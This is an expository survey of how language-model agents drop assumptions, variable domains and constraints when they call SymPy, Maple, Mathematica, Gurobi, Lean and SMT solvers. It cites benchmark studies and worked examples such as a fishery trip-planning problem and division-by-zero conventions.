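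By default, SymPy's `solve` command also excludes invalid solutions that make a denominator zero, according to SymPy's *Solving Guidance*. The guide lists keeping these solutions as an option that can speed up `solve`. A model that keeps them after a slow or failed call has to check the denominators itself.

### Constraints from a library of formulas

The Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF) is an online reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It stores many of its formulas with their constraints, so it is useful for studying what happens when software passes those constraints to an algebra system.

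Cohl, Greiner-Petter and Schubotz (2018), in *Automated Symbolic and Numerical Testing of DLMF Formulae using Computer Algebra Systems*, translated 2,405 of 4,078 DLMF formulas into Maple with a rule-based program. For an equation, Maple then tried to simplify the difference between the two sides to zero. The researchers report that supplying the formulas' constraints as assumptions significantly improved Maple's ability to simplify, but they give no separate figure for this effect. The number of verified formulas rose from 481 to 660 because they converted expressions to other forms first.

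Even simple constraints needed translation. Maple doesn't accept 0 < x < 1 as a single assumption, so the program had to write x > 0 and x < 1 separately. It also had to interpret "n = 0, 1, 2, …" as meaning that n is a non-negative integer.

In a larger follow-up that added Mathematica, *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions*, Greiner-Petter, Cohl and colleagues (2022) supplied each formula's own constraints along with a few general assumptions, such as that x and y are real. When they added more assumptions, the systems simplified fewer formulas, so a caller can't expect better results just from declaring every assumption it can think of.

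In the follow-up, the program could read constraints attached directly to a formula but not those in the surrounding text, so the latter never reached the call. Mathematica verified 1,235 of 4,713 translated formulas symbolically. The researchers tested the rest numerically, and 1,784 of those failed, mainly because missing constraints or differences in branch conventions had led the program to test invalid values.

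As a check, researchers ran the numerical test on the 1,235 formulas that Mathematica had already verified, and 94 failed. In 79 of these, Mathematica returned an indeterminate or infinite value, which suggests that the test had used an excluded point. The other 15 contained one duplicate, leaving 14 distinct formulas. Twelve of them failed because the program had missed a constraint in the surrounding text, and the other two exposed a bug in Mathematica.

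Mathematica sometimes recovered a constraint that the program had missed. It reduced 65 of the differences to zero only under a condition, and 15 of those conditions matched constraints in the surrounding text. A language model can read that text directly, so it may lose fewer constraints of this kind than a rule-based program, but it doesn't apply the same rules every time.

The program also inherited constraints from the definitions of the functions in a formula. These constraints helped overall but were sometimes too strict. For example, the DLMF defines the gamma function, Γ, by an integral that requires an input with a positive real part. In a formula about Γ(iy) with y real, the real part of iy is always zero, so the inherited constraint ruled out every test value. The formula is still valid, because the gamma function extends beyond the range where that integral converges.

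One option in the call changed the formula itself. For the integral of e^(−t)/t from z to infinity, Mathematica returned the correct function, Γ(0, z), with the condition that z is real and positive. When the researchers turned conditions off with `GenerateConditions`, it returned Γ(0, z) + ln z. At z = 2, the correct value is about 0.049, but the second formula gives about 0.742.

### Early counts of tool-use errors

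Studies of language models with tools have counted many kinds of faulty call, but they seldom count missing conditions separately. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) examined a random sample of 50 errors by models that could use a calculator or a search engine. In the calculation setting, about 80% came from wrong input to the tool and about 20% from wrong conclusions after correct use. These percentages rest on fewer than 50 errors, because the sample covered both settings. The 80% figure shows that calls were a weak point in 2023, but not how often they lacked an assumption, since a calculator takes numbers rather than declared variables.

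Davis and Aaronson (2023), in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, wrote 105 science and mathematics problems and tested GPT-4 on each with both plug-ins. Across the three sets of problems, GPT-4 scored about 53 points with Wolfram Alpha, which takes questions in English or mathematical notation, and 58 with Code Interpreter. Davis and Aaronson consider the absolute scores meaningless because they chose the problems arbitrarily. They were more interested in what they called "interface" failures, in which GPT-4 struggled to phrase a problem so that the tool returned something useful.

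Anyone who reads the log can spot some failures. In one, GPT-4 called Wolfram Alpha 40 times to find the dates of the Hundred Years' War and then gave up. In another, it received a fraction with a 1,521-digit numerator and didn't request a decimal. It also sent calls that returned only what it had supplied, such as a request for F after stating that F = m·a.

A subtler error came from a problem that assumes IQ scores follow a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 15. It asks for which n the number of people with IQ n exceeds the number with IQ n + 1 by the most. The curve is steepest near 85, where it rises, and near 115, where it falls. GPT-4 with Code Interpreter got half marks because it failed to exclude the root near 85.

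Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, gave the same 105 problems to o1-preview, a newer OpenAI model, which got 15 wrong. On the IQ problem, it chose the point where the number of people rises fastest. OpenAI had stopped supporting plug-ins by then, so the better score doesn't show that models had learned to write better calls to Wolfram Alpha.

The follow-up also includes a lost convergence condition. The energies of some photons follow a bell curve with mean 2 electronvolts and standard deviation 0.01 electronvolts, restricted to positive values, and the task is to find the average wavelength. Wavelength is proportional to 1 divided by energy. The probability density near zero energy is about e^(−20,000) times its peak, which is not zero, so the integral diverges and the average is infinite. The model o1-preview gave a finite value. A code interpreter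 could easily miss the divergence as well, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds e^(−20,000) to zero.

### The 2026 SageMath study

*Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (Snopov and Magai, 2026) tested 15 systems, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 133 research-level problems drawn mostly from recent mathematics papers. Each system attempted every problem once without tools and once with up to 15 calls to SageMath and a documentation search. Symbolic comparison and a panel of AI judges determined which answers were correct.

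Every system scored higher with tools, by 9.7 percentage points on average. Qwen 3.7-Max gained the most, rising from 42.1% to 69.9%, while Kimi K2.7 gained only 1.5 points. GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 75.2%. Snopov and Magai caution that they can't attribute the gains to SageMath alone, because the tool setting also changed the instructions and added the documentation search.

The systems' SageMath calls raised 2,547 exceptions, which are errors that stop the code and return a message.

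| Exception | Number | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| TypeError | 786 | wrong handling of SageMath's mathematical objects |
| NameError | 664 | a variable that the current call has not defined |
| AttributeError | 426 | a property or method that the object lacks |
| SyntaxError | 336 | invalid code, mostly from Grok 4.3 |
| Other | 335 | various, such as an invalid value or a failed import |

The totals ranged from 31 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 459 for DeepSeek 3.2. After a failed call, the chance that the next one ran successfully varied from 16% to 77%.

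These figures don't measure missing assumptions, because omitting `positive=True` raises no exception. Each SageMath call started in a fresh interpreter, without the definitions from earlier calls. Code that used `a` without redefining it stopped with a NameError, but code that redefined `a` without the assumption that it was positive could still run and return a result. Claude Opus 4.7 had no NameErrors, but that doesn't show whether it repeated its assumptions. Similarly, a successful call after a failure shows only that the new code ran.

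The systems solved four problems only when they worked without tools. Snopov and Magai write that for these problems the tool loop "destroyed solutions that pure reasoning had produced". A missing assumption could cause this, but so could a timeout or running out of tool calls.

### Studies of silent errors

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have counted how often models leave a known assumption out of an algebra-system call, though several examine related errors. *SemOPT* (2026), which concerns optimisation problems, distinguishes code that fails from code that runs but misrepresents the problem, for example through an invalid assumption. An omitted assumption would belong to the second group.

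*Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes such an error in software repair. The correct fix was to remove an automatic data conversion from a Python library, but Claude kept the conversion and added a warning in all five of its runs. GPT-5 made the same mistake in all five of its runs. If a model misreads "positive length" just as consistently, asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers won't expose the error.

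The closest example from algebra is in *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces* (2025). A model received a complex number from a symbolic computation when the problem required only the real part, 6. It reported either the whole complex number or 5.999. The paper classifies this as a loss of precision, although a missing restriction to real numbers can also produce unwanted complex output. *From Proof to Program* (2025) is the main study of tool-induced myopia, in which tool output replaces necessary reasoning. It looks for incorrect assumptions in written solutions rather than missing assumptions in calls.

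*Sketchpad* (2026) explains why a reliable tool can't solve the problem alone. It considers a model that answers questions by calling procedures, each guaranteed to follow its table of rules. The final answer can then be wrong only if a table, the transcription of the problem into a procedure's input, or the combination of the results is wrong. The chance of a wrong answer is therefore at most the sum of the chances of these three errors. Leaving out an assumption such as "a is positive" is a transcription error, which the guarantee doesn't cover because it applies only to what a procedure does with the input it receives.

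## Constraints and variable domains lost in optimisation models

An agent calling an algebra system usually has only a few assumptions to declare, but conditions make up most of an optimisation problem. The agent has to turn every limit and rule in the user's description into a constraint and give every variable a domain, such as the whole numbers. If it leaves out a constraint or domain, the solver still returns an optimum, which may even be correct for the numbers the user supplied.

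### From a word problem to solver code

NL4Opt, a benchmark of short optimisation problems written in words, includes one about a fishery that moves its catch by sled dog or truck. A sled-dog trip carries 100 fish and costs $50, while a truck trip carries 300 fish and costs $100. The budget is $1,000, sled dogs must make fewer trips than trucks, and the fishery wants to move as many fish as possible. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prints a formulation and solver code that a language model generated for this problem.

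The model first defines x as the number of sled-dog trips and y as the number of truck trips. The objective is to maximise 100x + 300y. The stated constraints are 50x + 100y ≤ 1,000, which keeps the trips within budget, and x < y, which requires fewer sled-dog trips than truck trips. The text omits two implicit constraints, which any reader would take for granted. Neither number can be negative, and both must be whole.

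The model then writes the formulation as code. In gurobipy, the Python interface to the commercial solver Gurobi, the whole-number requirement is a single argument:

`y = model.addVar(vtype=GRB.INTEGER)`

The shorter line `y = model.addVar()` creates a variable that can take fractional values. As with SymPy's `symbols('a')`, omitting the declaration raises no error and gives a less restricted variable.

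*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this path in terms of the problem description P, the symbolic formulation M and the solver code S. The result is structurally correct only if M captures everything in P and S carries out everything in M. An agent can therefore lose a condition while writing the formulation or while turning it into code.

In the fishery example, the description requires x < y, but the code has x ≤ y because the language model was instructed to write every "less than" as "at most". With a budget of $1,000 this makes no difference, since the best plan uses no sled dogs. With a budget of $150, the code would allow one trip of each kind and report 400 fish, but the correct answer is one truck trip and 300 fish. Because trips are whole numbers, the constraint x + 1 ≤ y would have preserved the strict inequality.

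### Correct optima from incomplete formulations

Suppose the agent omits the whole-number requirement. Trucks move three fish per dollar and sled dogs move two, so the best plan spends the entire budget on trucks. A $1,000 budget pays for 10 truck trips, which move 3,000 fish. Ten happens to be a whole number, so the incomplete formulation gives the right answer.

If the budget rises to $1,050, the same code returns 10.5 truck trips and 3,150 fish. The correct plan is 10 truck trips and one sled-dog trip, which move 3,100 fish. Rounding doesn't fix the result, because 11 truck trips would exceed the budget and 10 alone would move only 3,000 fish.

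A missing capacity limit can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose the fishery also says the trucks can make at most 11 trips before the fish spoil.

| Budget | Correct plan | Without the whole-number requirement | Without the truck limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 truck trips; 3,000 fish | correct | correct |
| $1,050 | 10 truck trips, 1 sled-dog trip; 3,100 fish | 10.5 truck trips; 3,150 fish | correct |
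| $1,200 | 11 truck trips, 2 sled-dog trips; 3,500 fish | correct | 12 truck trips; 3,600 fish |

At a budget of $1,000, neither omission affects the optimum, so comparing the answer with a known optimum would not detect either one. Each omission changes the optimum at a different budget. A user would probably question a plan with 10.5 truck trips, but a plan with 12 looks ordinary.

A missing constraint matters because companies reuse solver code with new data, and each reuse repeats the omission. Liu and colleagues have their system write code with named parameters instead of fixed numbers, so that the same formulation can serve 20 customers or 20,000.

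A user who notices a bad plan may not be able to tell the agent what is wrong. *TACIT* (2026), which concerns optimisation systems that learn from user corrections, points out that many different constraints, or a change to the objective, can explain a single correction. Suppose the fishery replies that the right plan at $1,200 is 11 truck trips and two sled-dog trips. The agent could add the true rule, at most 11 truck trips, or a false one, at least two sled-dog trips, and get the same plan either way. At $1,000 the false rule would lead to nine truck trips, two sled-dog trips and only 2,900 fish.

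### Expert labels for 6,292 outputs

Li and colleagues ran the largest of these studies of errors in optimisation formulations. They took 484 problems, mostly small, from five benchmarks. Specialists in operations research, the field that applies mathematics to planning decisions, certified a reference formulation and code for each problem. Thirteen language models then produced their own formulation and code for every problem, for a total of 6,292 outputs. Nine of the models were general-purpose, and the other four had been fine-tuned for optimisation.

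The specialists compared each output with the certified reference and labelled errors in four families: objective, variable, constraint and implementation. They accepted formulations that looked different from the reference but meant the same thing. If a mistake in the formulation carried over into the code, they didn't count it again as an implementation error.

They found variable errors in 1,126 outputs, implementation errors in 675, constraint errors in 571 and objective errors in 92. In total, 2,084 outputs (33%) contained an error, fewer than the sum of these counts because some had errors from more than one family.

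More than a quarter of the faulty outputs still matched the reference optimum, so a benchmark that checked only the optimum would have accepted them. These 580 structurally wrong outputs made up about 12% of the 4,788 that matched. That share ranged from 1.0% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 31.1% for ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B.

| Model | Matched the optimum | Wrong among matches | Variable errors | Constraint errors | Implementation errors |
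|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.2% | 1.0% | 14.7% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88.6% | 4.0% | 9.5% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 85.5% | 5.1% | 14.3% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.5-air | 82.2% | 5.3% | 15.1% | 6.2% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.5% | 5.6% | 17.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8b | 77.5% | 6.9% | 9.9% | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| LLMOPT-Qwen2.5-14B* | 76.2% | 13.6% | 21.7% | 7.0% | 11.8% |
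| OptMATH-Qwen2.5-7B* | 83.1% | 14.4% | 11.8% | 15.7% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-4b | 15.7% | 14.5% | 19.4% | 8.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 81.4% | 16.8% | 26.7% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B* | 90.3% | 20.4% | 14.5% | 16.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-32b | 70.9% | 24.5% | 39.3% | 3.9% | 12.2% |
| ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B* | 73.1% | 31.1% | 18.8% | 33.7% | 2.3% |

*Fine-tuned for optimisation. The three columns of errors show the share of all 484 outputs from each model.

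The fine-tuned models had constraint errors in 18% of their outputs, compared with 5% for the general-purpose models. About 20% of the fine-tuned models' outputs that matched the correct optimum still contained errors, compared with 8% for the general-purpose models. SIRL, trained with rewards based on solver results, matched the optimum more often than any other model but ranked seventh by share of fully correct outputs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the four fine-tuned models are also small and built on older base models.

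Qwen3-4b, a very small model, distorts the total by producing 397 of the 675 implementation errors. The other models produced 278 in 5,808 outputs.

### Dropped conditions within the four families

Li and colleagues also divide the four families into 83 types of error. Some of these are dropped conditions, but every family also contains other mistakes.

| Family | Number of types | Types that lose or weaken a condition | Other types in the family |
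|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | 18 | whole-number variable made continuous; wrong range of values; wrong sign | wrong thing being decided; missing time index; redundant variables |
| Constraint | 31 | missing balance, path, capacity or starting conditions; missing default rules; equality weakened to an inequality | reversed inequality; sum over the wrong items; constraint too strict |
| Implementation | 16 | constraint absent from the code; wrong variable type; wrong bounds | wrong objective direction; misreported result |
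| Objective | 18 | firm requirement turned into a preference | wrong cost coefficient; missing cost |

The specialists labelled the 6,292 outputs only by family. More specific labels would have cost much more, and Li and colleagues judged that they would also have been less reliable, because neighbouring types are hard to tell apart and several errors can interact in one output. The study therefore doesn't show how many of the 1,126 variable errors were lost domains. At most 1,126 formulations lost a domain, and the true number could be far smaller. Even the type "wrong range of values" includes ranges that are too narrow, and another type in the family covers models that wrongly force a divisible quantity, such as litres of fuel, to be whole.

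The same applies to the 571 constraint errors, which include reversed and overly strict constraints as well as missing ones. Some lost domains are counted as implementation errors instead, because the formulation declared a variable to be a whole number and the code didn't. Li and colleagues also built a separate set of outputs with one planted error each, but they chose how many cases of each type to include, so those counts don't measure how often models make each mistake.

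The per-model figures support the narrow inference that outputs with variable errors can still match the correct optimum in practice, as in the fishery example. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite produced 66 faulty outputs that matched the optimum, but all 484 of its outputs contained only 56 objective, constraint and implementation errors combined. At least 10 of the 66 must therefore have contained a variable error.

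These rates shouldn't be applied to the strongest current models. Li and colleagues left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro because the 484 problems were too easy for them to produce enough errors to study. They report that such models can still make structural mistakes on harder problems, but the experts would also have found those problems much harder to label.

### Constraint recall

A more direct way to measure missing constraints is to compare them one by one with a reference list. Refai and Ahmed (2025), in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, define

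constraint recall = TP/(TP + FN),

where TP is the number of reference constraints that the model produced and FN is the number it missed. Constraint precision is TP/(TP + FP), where FP counts constraints that the model added without a counterpart in the reference.

The main example is a problem of assigning aircraft to routes. The reference formulation has four constraints: aircraft availability, demand on each route, capacity, and the requirement that certain variables be 0 or 1. The language model included the availability and demand constraints, omitted the other two, and added a constraint that variables can't be negative. Its recall was therefore 2/4 and its precision 2/3. The optimality gap, which is the relative difference between its formulation's optimum and the true one, was still zero.

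Refai and Ahmed tested GPT-5 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek Math 7B, on four problems with six prompts each, for a total of 72 runs. According to their tables, the models missed at least one constraint in 23 runs, and 12 of these still had an optimality gap of zero. In one run on a diet problem, which asks for the cheapest food that meets nutritional requirements, GPT-5 omitted three of the five constraints (a recall of 0.40) and still had a gap of zero. Refai and Ahmed describe its behaviour there as "partial but mostly correct", which understates the omission.

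The prompt affected recall on the hardest problem, in which aircraft must land within time windows and a safe distance apart. GPT-5's recall was 0.75 with four of the prompts because it only partly enforced the separation rules. Its recall was 1.00 when the prompt asked it to draft three formulations and choose the best, and when separate steps asked for the variables, objective and constraints.

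Refai and Ahmed conclude that solver performance depends mainly on complete and numerically accurate constraints. The conclusion is plausible, but their statistics support it only weakly. The correlation between recall and the optimality gap was only −0.39, and one run probably accounts for much of it. Llama had a recall of 0.33 and a gap of 160 on the aircraft assignment, while every other listed gap was 1 or less. Four problems are also too few to estimate how often models miss constraints in general.

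Recall weights every constraint equally. Omitting a demand constraint lowers recall as much as omitting the rule that quantities can't be negative, although the solver may apply that rule by default.

### A hidden lower bound in gurobipy

In gurobipy, a variable has a lower bound of zero unless the code specifies another. This suits numbers of trucks and quantities of food, but is wrong for anything that can be negative, such as a monthly profit or a change in stock.

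Klamkin, Deza and colleagues (2025), in *DualSchool*, encountered the problem when they tested language models on writing the dual of a linear programme, an exercise from introductory optimisation courses. A linear programme is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Every linear programme has a companion problem, its dual, which has the same optimal value if the original has an optimum. The dual's variables often have to be zero or negative.

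To express x ≤ 0, a language model may write `model.addVar(ub=0)`. This forces x to equal zero because the lower bound defaults to zero, and allowing negative values requires adding `lb=-GRB.INFINITY`. A reader who compares `ub=0` with x ≤ 0 would think the translation is correct, since the default lower bound doesn't appear in the code. Klamkin and colleagues list this error among the common mistakes in almost-correct answers, based on an informal review without counts.

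A solver's default can also restore a condition that the language model omitted. In Refai and Ahmed's diet problem, DeepSeek Math repeatedly left out the rule that food quantities can't be negative, yet the optimum was correct. Refai and Ahmed solved the formulations with Gurobi, whose default bound may have supplied the missing rule. If so, the same formulation could give a different answer in a system that lets variables be negative by default.

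DualSchool contains over 1,300 linear programmes and checks the structure of each answer as well as its optimal value. The structural check represents the answer and the correct formulation as graphs of variables and constraints, removes harmless differences such as the order of constraints, and tests whether the graphs are identical. Phi 4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, had the best result. On problems from NL4Opt, 53.7% of its answers had the right optimal value and 47.8% had the right structure. On NLP4LP, the figures were 46.8% and 30.8%. When an answer had the right value but the wrong structure, the most common mistake was omitting a variable bound that happened to be redundant.

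Comparing optimal values is an especially poor test for this exercise, because a model could return the original problem unchanged and pass. All but two of the main models could correctly describe how to form a dual, so they failed mostly in carrying out the procedure. These were small and medium-sized open models, none newer than 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The gurobipy default, however, applies to code written by any model.

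### Implicit constraints from standard problem types

Liu and colleagues noticed a similar gap between knowing a rule and applying it. They asked GPT-4o mini to maximise the water that a network of canals can carry from reservoir 0 to reservoir 8. The language model limited each canal to its capacity but didn't require the water entering an intermediate reservoir to equal the water leaving it, so the optimal solution fills every canal.

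For example, suppose reservoir 0 feeds reservoir 1 through a canal that can carry 10 units a day, and reservoir 1 feeds reservoir 8 through a canal that can carry 4. The incomplete formulation maximises the water leaving reservoir 0 and gives 10, although only 4 can reach reservoir 8. The answer would be right if the second canal could carry 10 or more.

GPT-4o mini did recognise the task as a maximum flow problem, a standard type in operations research. When Liu and colleagues asked it for the usual formulation of that type, it included the balance rule. Opt-Verifier builds on this observation. It prompts a language model to go through these steps:

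1. Identify the standard problem type and its variant, and list the usual constraints, any implicit ones and any special requirements.
2. Write the formulation with that list in the prompt.
3. Describe the finished formulation as a second list, and compare it with the original list to find omissions.
4. Describe the solver's solution in words, and check it against the problem for contradictions.
5. Revise the formulation.

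The instructions also cover variable domains, telling the model to use whole numbers for things such as people and units of production, and continuous variables for water, land, time and the like. For the fishery, the list of implicit constraints required the number of trips to be whole and non-negative, and the solver code included both conditions.

Comparing the lists can reveal an omission whatever the data, but checking the solution works only if the omission changes the solution. In a warehouse problem, the check showed that a closed warehouse was still supplying 90 units to a customer, because the formulation didn't link deliveries to the decision to open the warehouse. In the fishery problem, the same check would show nothing wrong with 10 truck trips at $1,000, even if the formulation allowed fractional trips.

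With GPT-4o mini, Opt-Verifier found the optimal solution much more often than a plain prompt did.

| Benchmark | Problems | Plain prompt | Opt-Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 289 | 64.6% | 96.5% |
| Mamo ComplexLP | 211 | 27.9% | 66.7% |
| ComplexOR | 19 | 31.5% | 78.9% |
| IndustryOR | 100 | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| OptMATH | 166 | 15.6% | 34.3% |

Part of the difference depends on the benchmarks, some of which have faulty reference answers. The improvement is smaller but still substantial on cleaned versions, where the scores were 61.2% and 86.0% for NL4Opt and 38.1% and 52.3% for IndustryOR.

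Removing only the comparison of lists reduced accuracy on IndustryOR the most, from 45% to 29%, while removing only the check of the solution reduced it to 41%. On Mamo ComplexLP, the two had roughly equal effects. The full method still failed on nearly half of that benchmark's maximum flow problems, the type that motivated it, although it raised accuracy on them from 16% with step-by-step prompting to 56%.

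The method also detected constraint errors less reliably than variable errors. In a test on real mistakes by language models, comparing the lists caught 67% of constraint errors and 83% of variable errors, while checking the solution caught 79% and 95%. Liu and colleagues also attribute 37.3% of errors on NL4Opt and 20.0% on Mamo ComplexLP to missing constraints. These figures are closer to a direct count than the families in the OptArgus study, but they don't separate stated constraints from implicit ones.

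All the accuracy figures measure whether the method found the optimal solution. Li and colleagues showed that a faulty formulation can still produce the correct optimum, so a score of 96.5% on NL4Opt doesn't mean that 96.5% of the formulations contained every condition.

Some of the formulations that Liu and colleagues print as successes are missing conditions, in addition to the fishery's x < y. Their description of the canal problem limits the balance rule to intermediate reservoirs, but the formula applies it to all of them. Read literally, it requires as much water to enter reservoir 0 as leaves it. In another example, a salesperson visits five cities and returns home. The formulation includes a standard set of inequalities that prevent separate loops, but it omits the exception for the starting city. Adding the inequalities along any complete tour then gives 25 ≤ 20, so no tour is possible.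 The accompanying code leaves out the starting city and avoids the contradiction, but a user who received only the formulation would have the faulty version.

An agent can also add a constraint that doesn't belong when a problem resembles a standard type. In maximum flow problems, the amount entering each intermediate point must equal the amount leaving. Reservoirs store water, so their daily inflow and outflow can differ. An agent that applies the maximum flow rule to a reservoir could exclude a plan that draws on stored water, and the user wouldn't know unless the agent listed the assumption.

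## Proof assistants and logic solvers that give undefined expressions a value

An optimisation solver can return the correct optimum even when the formulation is missing a constraint. In a proof assistant, a claim that needs a condition is usually false without it, so it cannot be proved. However, proof assistants such as Lean assign a value to expressions like 1/0, which makes some claims true without their usual conditions. Many logic solvers also allow 1/0 to take any value that satisfies the user's constraints.

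### Totalised operations in Lean

When an agent uses Lean, the model translates the user's claim into a formal statement and writes a proof. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks whether the proof establishes that statement, but not whether the statement matches the user's claim.

A function in Lean must return a value for every input of the declared type. Real division accepts any two real numbers, so 1/0 needs a value. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, sets the inverse of zero to zero, which makes a/0 equal to 0 for every a. Lean users call such a placeholder a junk value. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, give three examples of these totalised operations:

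| Expression | Ordinary meaning | Value in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 2/0 | undefined | 0 |
| √(−1) in the real numbers | undefined | 0 |
| 2 − 3 in the natural numbers | −1, which is not a natural number | 0 |

Mathlib's real square root function accepts any real number. *An introduction to the real numbers*, a set of course notes from Imperial College London, introduces this design under the heading "Garbage in, garbage out".

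Subtraction in Lean can make a true claim false even when nothing in the original problem is undefined. One problem in FormalMath, a large set of Lean problems, concerns the set M of numbers a² + 1 and the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N contains 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, while M contains 2, 5, 10 and so on, so M is a subset of N. The Lean version declares b a natural number. At b = 1, Lean evaluates 1 − 4 as 0 and adds 5, giving 5 instead of 2. It also gets 5 at b = 2 and b = 3, so N starts at 5 and M, which contains 2, is no longer a subset of it. Declaring the numbers as integers would have avoided this.

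### A missing condition that Lean exposes and one that it accepts

The rule (a/b)·b = a requires b ≠ 0. Suppose a model omits this condition and tries to prove the rule in Lean for all real a and b. Lean defines 6/0 as 0, so at a = 6 and b = 0 the left side is 0·0 = 0, while the right side is 6. The statement is therefore false and every attempted proof fails, which is a reason to look for the missing condition. Mathlib states this rule only for an invertible b, and its version of a·b/b = a includes the hypothesis b ≠ 0.

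For the same reason, Lean exposes the missing condition a ≠ 0 if a model's output states that b/a always solves ax = b. In Lean, x/x = 1 also fails at x = 0, although many computer algebra systems automatically simplify x/x to 1.

In Lean, the equation x²/x = x holds for every real x. For nonzero x, this is ordinary cancellation. At x = 0, the left side is 0/0, which Lean evaluates as 0, and the right side is also 0. The kernel therefore accepts a proof that does not assume x ≠ 0. The proof is correct, but a user who hears that Lean has verified the formula for all real numbers will probably conclude that the left side is defined at zero.

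Claims that a solution exists can be more misleading. *Semantics of Division for Polynomial Solvers* (Brown, 2024) gives the example (x² + 1)/x² ≤ 1, which has no solution in ordinary mathematics because the numerator is always larger than the denominator. But if division by zero gives zero, x = 0 is a solution, since 0 ≤ 1. Brown mentions that Isabelle and ACL2 also use this convention. An agent that used any of these systems to confirm a solution exists could obtain a valid proof and still give the user a wrong answer.

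### Why proof assistants use total functions

A proof assistant could instead require every division to come with a proof that the divisor is nonzero. Mathlib has an operation that works roughly this way. In a discussion on Lean Zulip (2025), the community's chat forum, a contributor suggested writing 1/((2/3) + (4/5)) with this operation to see why people avoid it. The expression contains three divisions, so it needs three guarantees that a divisor is nonzero before anyone can prove anything about it.

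Total functions also make many rules shorter. In an earlier discussion on Lean Zulip (2023), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gave his standard example, (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c. Both sides are zero when c = 0, so the rule doesn't need the condition c ≠ 0. Sebastien Gouezel added the example of the change of variables formula for integrals. Users can apply it without first proving that the function is integrable, because Mathlib gives both sides the value 0 when it isn't.

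None of this lets Lean prove a contradiction, because the rules that depend on a nonzero divisor still include that condition. In Rocq Discourse's *Division and Mod by 0*, a thread about the proof assistant Rocq, a contributor argues that such proofs verify more than conventional ones because they also cover a zero divisor. This argument works well for a formula claimed for all values. For example, a proof that x²/x = x for every real x also proves it for every nonzero x, which is the ordinary theorem. The argument doesn't work for a claim that a solution exists, because the only solution may be at a point where the divisor is zero, as in Brown's inequality.

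The logical alternatives also have drawbacks. In a three-valued logic, a statement can be true, false or undefined. In *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, Paulson (2021) objects that adopting such a logic would mean giving up classical logic for little benefit.

The mathematician James Hanson disputes a different defence, that "undefined" has no place in mathematics. On Lean Zulip (2026) he replied that mathematicians use the concept "literally all the time", for example with division by zero and limits that don't converge. Reservoir's *Some Junk Theorems in Lean* collects strange statements that Lean accepts. One of them, already in Mathlib, gives a value for the Riemann zeta function at 1, where it is normally undefined.

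These positions are compatible. Total functions are convenient for people who know the conventions and write theorems with them in mind. In *divide by zero*, Wayne defends 1/0 = 0 as mathematically consistent but warns that a good choice for a theorem prover may be a bad one for a programming language. An agent's user is in a position similar to a programmer's, since the user almost certainly means ordinary division and may never see the formal statement.

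### Division by zero in logic solvers

Many logic solvers read problems in a common language, SMT-LIB. *Reals* (Tinelli, 2010), the part of the standard that covers real arithmetic, defines division as a total function that matches ordinary division whenever the divisor is nonzero. This means 3/0 has a value, but the standard "imposes no constraints" on what it is. A solver may assign it any number, and may assign unrelated numbers to 1/0 and 2/0.

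Brown's example is the equation 3/x² + 2 = 0. It has no ordinary solution, because the left side is greater than 2 for any nonzero x. Under SMT-LIB it is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of values makes it true, in this case x = 0 and 3/0 = −2.

Microsoft's *Arithmetic*, part of the documentation for the solver Z3, confirms that Z3 allows division by zero and leaves the result unspecified. An answer on the programming forum Stack Overflow, *what does this output from z3 mean*, shows what a caller receives. The code asks for an integer a with `a > 2` and `a / 0 == 5`, and Z3 prints

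`sat`
`[a = 3]`

The solution depends on 3/0 being 5, but the printed output omits this condition. In a longer problem, where the zero divisor is an expression such as `x - y`, a language model could easily report the solution without detecting the division by zero.

The simplest remedy is to add the missing condition as a constraint. With x ≠ 0 added, the equation 3/x² + 2 = 0 has no solution. Another option, which Microsoft suggests, is to wrap each division in an if-then-else expression that sets the result when the divisor is zero. This makes the result predictable, but x = 0 can still satisfy the constraints if the chosen value makes them true.

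SMT-LIB's convention is stricter than Lean's for claims about all values, because such a claim must hold for every possible choice of 0/0. The formula x²/x = x fails at x = 0 if 0/0 is 7, so a logic solver would not confirm it without the condition x ≠ 0. This freedom to choose causes trouble when the solver searches for a solution, because it needs only one choice that makes the formula true.

Computer algebra systems have a third approach. According to Brown, Mathematica's `Resolve` and Maple's `QuantifierElimination` add the condition that each denominator is nonzero before they clear it. The three conventions give different answers to the same questions:

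| Convention | x²/x = x for every real x | (x² + 1)/x² ≤ 1 for some x | 3/x² + 2 = 0 for some x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by zero gives 0 (Lean, Isabelle, ACL2) | true | true | false |
| Division by zero can give any value (SMT-LIB reals) | not guaranteed | satisfiable | satisfiable |
| Denominators must be nonzero (`Resolve`, `QuantifierElimination`) | false | false | false |

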